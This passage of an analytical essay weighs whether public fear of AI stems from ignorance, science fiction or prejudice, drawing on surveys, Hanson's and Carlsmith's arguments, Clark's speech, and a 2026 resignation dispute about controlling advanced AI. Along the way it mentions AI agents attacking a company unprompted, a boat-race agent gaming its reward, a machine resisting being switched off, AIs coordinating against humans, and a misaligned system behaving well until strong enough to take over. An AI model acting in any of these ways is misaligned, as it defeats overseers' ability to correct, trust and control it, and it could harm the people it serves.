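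Hilliard and colleagues cite figures from a forecasting tournament to suggest that the threat is low. The AI experts there put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 3%, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general, put it at 0.38%. Both figures are small, but the experts' is about eight times as high. If ignorance of AI drove the fear, the experts should have given the lower figure.

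An engineer can know how to train a language model without having read the argument for why a machine might resist being switched off. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field reported in 2025, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind that argument. The experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Someone who fears AI because they accept the argument may be mistaken, but their fear doesn't come from ignorance.

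All these comparisons have the same weakness, because people choose how much to learn about AI. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are afraid of AI, and learning about it never changes anyone's mind. If 20% of the people who aren't afraid take a course in AI, but only 5% of those who are afraid do, the course will have 100 students who aren't afraid and 25 who are. One in five students will be afraid, compared with more than half of everyone else, so the course will appear to reduce fear even though it has no effect.

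The bias can also make people who are familiar with AI look more fearful. Anxious people may start using AI because they want to keep their jobs, which could explain why the users in Turkey were more anxious. People who fear a catastrophe may join the field to prevent one, and then appear in surveys as worried experts. Correlations can't separate these possibilities from a real effect of knowledge on fear.

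To test whether learning about AI changes how much people fear it, researchers must decide at random who learns what. In the two experiments that come closest, people worried more about AI catastrophe after reading headlines about it (Hoes and Gilardi) and felt more threatened by robots after learning from videos that robots could disobey (Złotowski). Headlines and videos teach people little, but the results suggest that the effect of information depends on its content. A lesson on how chatbots predict words might calm people, while one on what the agents did at Hugging Face might not.

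Long discussion doesn't necessarily lead informed people to agree either. In a Forecasting Research Institute project published in 2024, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent eight weeks exchanging arguments and evidence. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups knew a great deal by the end, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. Much of their disagreement must therefore have come from something other than missing facts about AI.

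Researchers could test the ignorance theory by teaching a random half of a large group how AI systems work and what they have done, then asking everyone whether a chatbot feels like someone to them and, separately, whether they expect AI to harm people. If Macrine is right, the lessons would hardly change the answers to the first question. Her theory doesn't predict how they would affect the answers to the second.

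## Fear of the unknown as an argument in the public debate, 2018 to 2026

Psychologists study why unfamiliar minds frighten people, and critics of the warnings about AI often use the answer as a rebuttal. These critics say people fear AI only because it is strange, or because it reminds them of something else they fear.

### Capitalism and the Terminator

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said in a 2021 interview that most fears of AI are best understood as fears of capitalism. He had made a similar argument at the end of 2017 in an essay for BuzzFeed News, which took up Elon Musk's example of an AI that keeps improving itself to pick more strawberries until it has covered the world in strawberry fields. Chiang suggested that technologists believe such stories because their own companies already behave like this.

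Chiang may be right about many people, since Uğur and Dursun's survey found more suspicion of the people who use AI than of AI itself. But his comparison doesn't make the strawberry machine less plausible. If companies made up of people with consciences can chase a narrow goal at everyone else's expense, a machine without a conscience might do so too. Russell made a similar comparison to fossil fuel companies when he argued that the danger was real.

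LeCun blames science fiction, especially the *Terminator* films. Films probably do shape what people picture when they imagine hostile AI, but someone could also pick up a serious argument from them. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the military computer Skynet attacks humanity after its operators panic and try to switch it off, and Russell's coffee robot presses its button for the same reason. The blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* makes the same charge against people who expect AI to bring a golden age, tracing their ideas to the same postwar science fiction. If borrowing from fiction discredited a forecast, it would discredit the optimistic ones too.

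### Hanson's charge of othering

Robin Hanson has made the fullest case that people fear AI because it is different. In April 2023, after thousands of people signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research, he asked in his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* why we are so willing to "other" AIs. He blamed prejudice against "a metal mind" and a fear of change, made stronger because nobody knows what future AIs will be like.

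On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that chatbots had mainly given people a clear view of a future they would have disliked anyway:

1. Human cultures are very flexible.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, they have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy.
3. That pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.
4. Our descendants will therefore soon have very different values from ours, even without AI. Some of them may live alongside us and be more powerful than we are.

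At fifty times the present pace, a thousand years of change would take twenty years. The conclusion depends on this bold forecast. Hanson thinks that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had seen them coming. He thinks the public rejected nuclear energy in this way fifty years ago.

Hanson's calm about AI also depends on forecasts. He expects many competing companies to improve AI gradually, to test it heavily because they are liable for the damage it does, and to sell systems that obey the law. One AI could suddenly outgrow all the others only if a single project made, and kept secret, a huge advance that improved nearly every ability. He thinks advances that large, that broad or that secret are each rare.

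He considers the possibility that a coalition of AIs might kill most humans and take their property. He points out that working adults could do the same to pensioners but don't. He thinks they are stopped mainly by the law, social disapproval and fear of being the next victims, rather than by kindness. AIs would face similar threats. But the comparison leaves out that most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, while no AI expects to become human.

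Hanson also thinks that fear could create the danger, because AIs that resented being property might revolt if people were too afraid to free them. He expects freeing them to cost owners little, since AIs would be so easy to copy that competition would keep their wages close to what it costs to run them. Salib and Goldstein later made a similar proposal without assuming that AIs resent anything.

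### Carlsmith's reconstruction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), set out Hanson's argument in steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to murder everyone, overthrow governments and take property, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
2. Both beliefs are false.
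3. The extra fear of AIs is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

Carlsmith notes that the dispute is about whether the two beliefs are false. Hanson thinks AIs will resemble us because companies design them for human roles. Carlsmith replies that a system can learn to fit into the human economy without acquiring human values. He also doubts that laws would still protect people if AIs held most of the power.

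Hanson's other reason is that future humans will be less like us than we assume. Carlsmith argues that if our great-grandchildren would fill the world with things we find worthless, that would be a reason to influence human values too, not a reason to worry less about AI.

Hanson replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values in advance. Carlsmith answers that any being is glad to have the values it ended up with, even one that wanted as much suffering as possible. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood us. Aristotle defended slavery, but a good argument might have persuaded him to welcome its abolition. Hanson can't take comfort in this, because he denies that reasoning has driven most changes in values. Still, Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later minds will want.

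The reconstructed argument has another gap. Even if both beliefs about AI were false, the people who hold them might only be mistaken, not prejudiced. Someone who overestimates how dangerous sharks are because of a wrong statistic isn't prejudiced against sharks.

The charge of prejudice against metal also fits some of its targets badly. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky and others who expect catastrophe are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel, whatever they are made of. They fear what AIs might do, and Carlsmith argues that "not all fear is hatred". If Bob enjoys murder, he says, that difference from other people is a good reason to keep him away from power.

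One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks Hanson's better point is that AIs may not see themselves as a single group. Clever people could in theory unite against everyone else, but they have no common cause, and anyone who proposed it would risk exposure. The attack on Hugging Face counts somewhat against the hope that AIs won't unite, though many of the agents there shared a problem because they were working on the same kind of test.

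### The octopus and the bear

In the first essay of the same series, Carlsmith's shortest argument for worrying about AI is that advanced AIs would be like a second species on Earth, more powerful than we are, and that this is frightening. He calls the argument very far from airtight, partly because people get to build the AIs. He also regrets that it leaves so little room for wonder.

He illustrates the alternative with two documentaries. In *My Octopus Teacher*, the filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day to visit a wild octopus, which gradually lets him touch it. In *Grizzly Man*, Timothy Treadwell spends thirteen summers among bears in an Alaskan national park. He talks to them, pets them and refuses to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site said Treadwell had acted as though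 the bears were people in costumes.

Treadwell made the opposite mistake to othering by assuming that strange animals felt a kinship with him. Affection for a strange mind, like fear of the unknown, is a poor guide to what it wants. Carlsmith thinks AI will make Treadwell's mistake easier to make, because companies train it to seem human.

Carlsmith wants people to keep both attitudes. Treadwell could have done so at his camp, since an electric fence would not have harmed the bears much or required him to hate them. People could likewise limit what an AI can access while taking seriously the possibility that it matters morally.

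### Clark's creature in the dark

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used a child's fear of the dark, a classic example of fear of the unknown, to defend being afraid of AI. As a child, he saw shapes in his bedroom at night and took them for creatures that wanted to harm him. When he turned on the light, they were a lampshade or clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and find real creatures, while many people "desperately want to believe" they are only a pile of clothes.

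His evidence is less sinister than the image. He says that the larger AI systems become, the more they seem to recognise what they are, and that developers grow them without fully understanding them. He also describes an agent that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about in 2016. Its task was to finish a boat race in a video game, but it drove in circles, hitting the same high-scoring barrel and setting the boat on fire.

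The boat is a good example of misalignment, but it doesn't resemble a creature that wants to hurt a child. Clark says his argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious. It doesn't depend on calling AI a creature either, and the word encourages people to imagine that AI has motives, a question he leaves open.

Like Hanson, Clark also attributes his opponents' view to their wishes, and he says that some people spend huge sums to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. But some opponents also give arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can and should keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Whether they are right depends on how well people control AI, not on how much anyone wants to believe them.

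In the most practical part of the speech, Clark says he wants the public to demand information that bears on its fears, such as data about jobs or details of how AI systems misbehave. If fear grows where knowledge is missing, as Hanson says, demanding that information is a reasonable response.

### September 2026: a dispute about control

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September made the argument much more public. His posts were seen by 100 million people, according to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt."

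Coxon's argument was almost entirely about control. The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* reports that he called Anthropic's approach a "hubristic gamble". In his view, the company understood the danger but believed it had to win the race because others would be less careful. He wanted companies to agree to slow down, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Korea Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Hubinger supported him, saying Anthropic did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI more capable than humans would obey its creators. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

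Four days later, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on companies and governments to slow AI development together. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. The warning concerns what the agents could do, regardless of their goals. An earlier essay by Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. An astronomer who hopes to meet aliens says she would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. In that scene, the aliens are possible advisers, and the danger comes from a civilisation's own technology.

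Critics replied by questioning the motives of the people giving the warnings. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026) reports that President Trump described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that if the companies really believe in the danger, it would be monstrous not to act on it. If they don't, they must be talking about it for other reasons, perhaps to impress investors before selling shares or to attract engineers. But Coxon had already described another possibility. A company may sincerely believe in the danger and still keep building because it thinks its rivals would be worse, even if that reasoning is bad.

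Vice President JD Vance took a more complicated position. He told AI companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." In the same interview, quoted in NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*, he said that everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest, not cynical. He objected to global regulation and wanted the companies to give others tools to defend themselves. But he also called the industry's requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said that Americans should not be scared, according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026). *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) calls this position a "half-skeptical act" with an eye to Republican politics after Trump.

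Vance used "Frankenstein" to mean a monster that its makers can't control. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the maker, and his creature begins by wanting company. It turns to murder after its maker abandons it and people frightened by its appearance drive it away. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," it tells him. The novel fits Hanson's warning about fear better than Vance's warning about regulation, although it shows only that such a story is imaginable.

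In October Vance compared the excitement about AI with the COVID-19 pandemic. He said the risks were real but that governments' measures did not always match the size of a problem, according to 72news.ru's *Вэнс сравнил ажиотаж вокруг ИИ с пандемией коронавируса* (2026), a Russian summary of his NBC interview. One can accept this argument about proportion without believing that the danger is imaginary or that the people who warn of it are lying.

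### "Why would it want to?"

Other commentators did ask about the machine's motives. Franzen, a technology journalist, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value our existence. He expects the worst harm to come from people who use AI against other people. That expectation is plausible, but his first claim assumes that intelligence brings good values, which contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. His fallback is that people could defend themselves with other powerful AIs, provided those AIs stayed on our side. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the threatening AI's motives.

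Juan Diego Raimondi, an AI architect at the company Making Sense, gave a different answer to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. He made Hawking's point about the ants, using a road as his example instead of a dam, and called it speculation. Cashmore thinks people imagine AI rising against humanity because they assume it has human emotions and drives, though he accepts that competition could lead a system to preserve itself.

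Neither side has explained very clearly how AI would kill everyone. One of Newport's readers complained of never seeing an explanation in the news. A week after resigning, Coxon admitted that specific scenarios were very hard to convey, according to Digi24's Romanian report *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*. He also said that slowing down could reduce the risk to 0%, which nobody can promise.

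Public opinion seems to have moved quickly. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people, dated 9 September, in which 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. A Bloomberg journalist said a year's worth of change had happened in one week. Blue Rose works mostly with Democrats, and a technology policy institute has accused it of asking leading questions in its AI polls. If the change was real, it's weak evidence about AI, because people had learned that insiders were frightened but not much about the goals of AI systems.

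### When the origin of a fear counts as evidence

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 article in his newsletter The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng lists what people may gain by frightening others about AI. He mentions companies that want governments to burden their competitors, founders who want investors to think their product is powerful, and people who enjoy attention or want to play the saviour. He adds that people praised for a mild warning may feel obliged to give stronger ones. But he also says that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about the issues themselves matter most.

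His method works just as well on people who aren't afraid. Trump expects AI to be the greatest engine of economic growth in history, so he has a reason to want the warnings to be false. Franzen says he has loved generative AI since he first tried it. DeWitt, in *Beware your emotional firewall*, suggests that people dismiss the danger to protect themselves from a thought they can't bear. These motives may influence some people, but they aren't evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

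A speaker's motives are relevant to whether they are sincere. Coxon gave up his job just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes it harder to believe that he was advertising the company, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Newport accepts that the companies believe in superintelligence, but thinks this belief is the problem because it led OpenAI to run reckless experiments in July.

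As with the angler who distrusted every company, it matters more whether a person's fear or calm responds to the facts. Suppose 10 of every 100 new technologies are seriously dangerous. Anna fears all 100, and Ben fears none. Carla looks at each case, and fears 8 of the 10 dangerous technologies and 18 of the 90 harmless ones.

| | Judgements that are right, out of 100 | Chance of danger when this person is afraid | Chance of danger when this person is calm |
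|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 10% | She is never calm |
| Ben | 90 | He is never afraid | 10% |
| Carla | 80 | 31% | 3% |

Ben is right most often, but we learn nothing from his calm because he would be just as calm if the danger were real. Carla makes more mistakes, but only her judgment is informative. A list of past panics that came to nothing therefore counts against Anna, but it doesn't show that Ben knows anything about AI.

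Some of the public's fear is probably like Anna's. If Hanson is right that people recoil from almost any detailed picture of the distant future, a harmless future would alarm them too, so their alarm about AI adds little to the case that it is dangerous. This is a fair reply to someone whose only evidence is that many people are worried, but it doesn't rebut Omohundro or Russell, who gave reasons that anyone can check.

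Hanson also tried to explain disagreement among informed people this way. In a forecasting tournament, AI experts, nuclear experts and others had discussed several dangers with superforecasters, and he noted that AI was the only danger on which long discussion had failed to close the gap between them. His best single explanation was that some people "other" AIs more. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested instead that forecasters of nuclear war or climate change can use history and shared models to reach agreement, while AI has few precedents that could change anyone's mind. The tournament can't show which explanation is right, so it is poor evidence of prejudice.

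Another reader of Overcoming Bias asked Hanson whether he thought any outcome could be "actually bad", or whether every fear of AI was fear of a strange future. The question is fair, because someone who explained away every worry would be as unresponsive as Anna. In his Quillette essay, Hanson describes mass starvation and a violent revolt as real disasters, and gives reasons for thinking them unlikely. Those reasons are more useful than his diagnosis of people's fears because people can argue with them.

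This test is harder to apply to AI than to most technologies, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes this point against Hanson's trust in customers and testing, since a misaligned superintelligence would hardly hurt its maker's sales before it was ready to take over. If so, good behaviour should reassure us only a little. But people who fear AI for this reason should be able to say what would reassure them, such as a reliable way to read a system's goals from its internal workings. If nothing would, they are in Anna's position. Those who think AI is safe should also say what would worry them. Before July 2026, many could have said AI agents attacking a real company without being told to.
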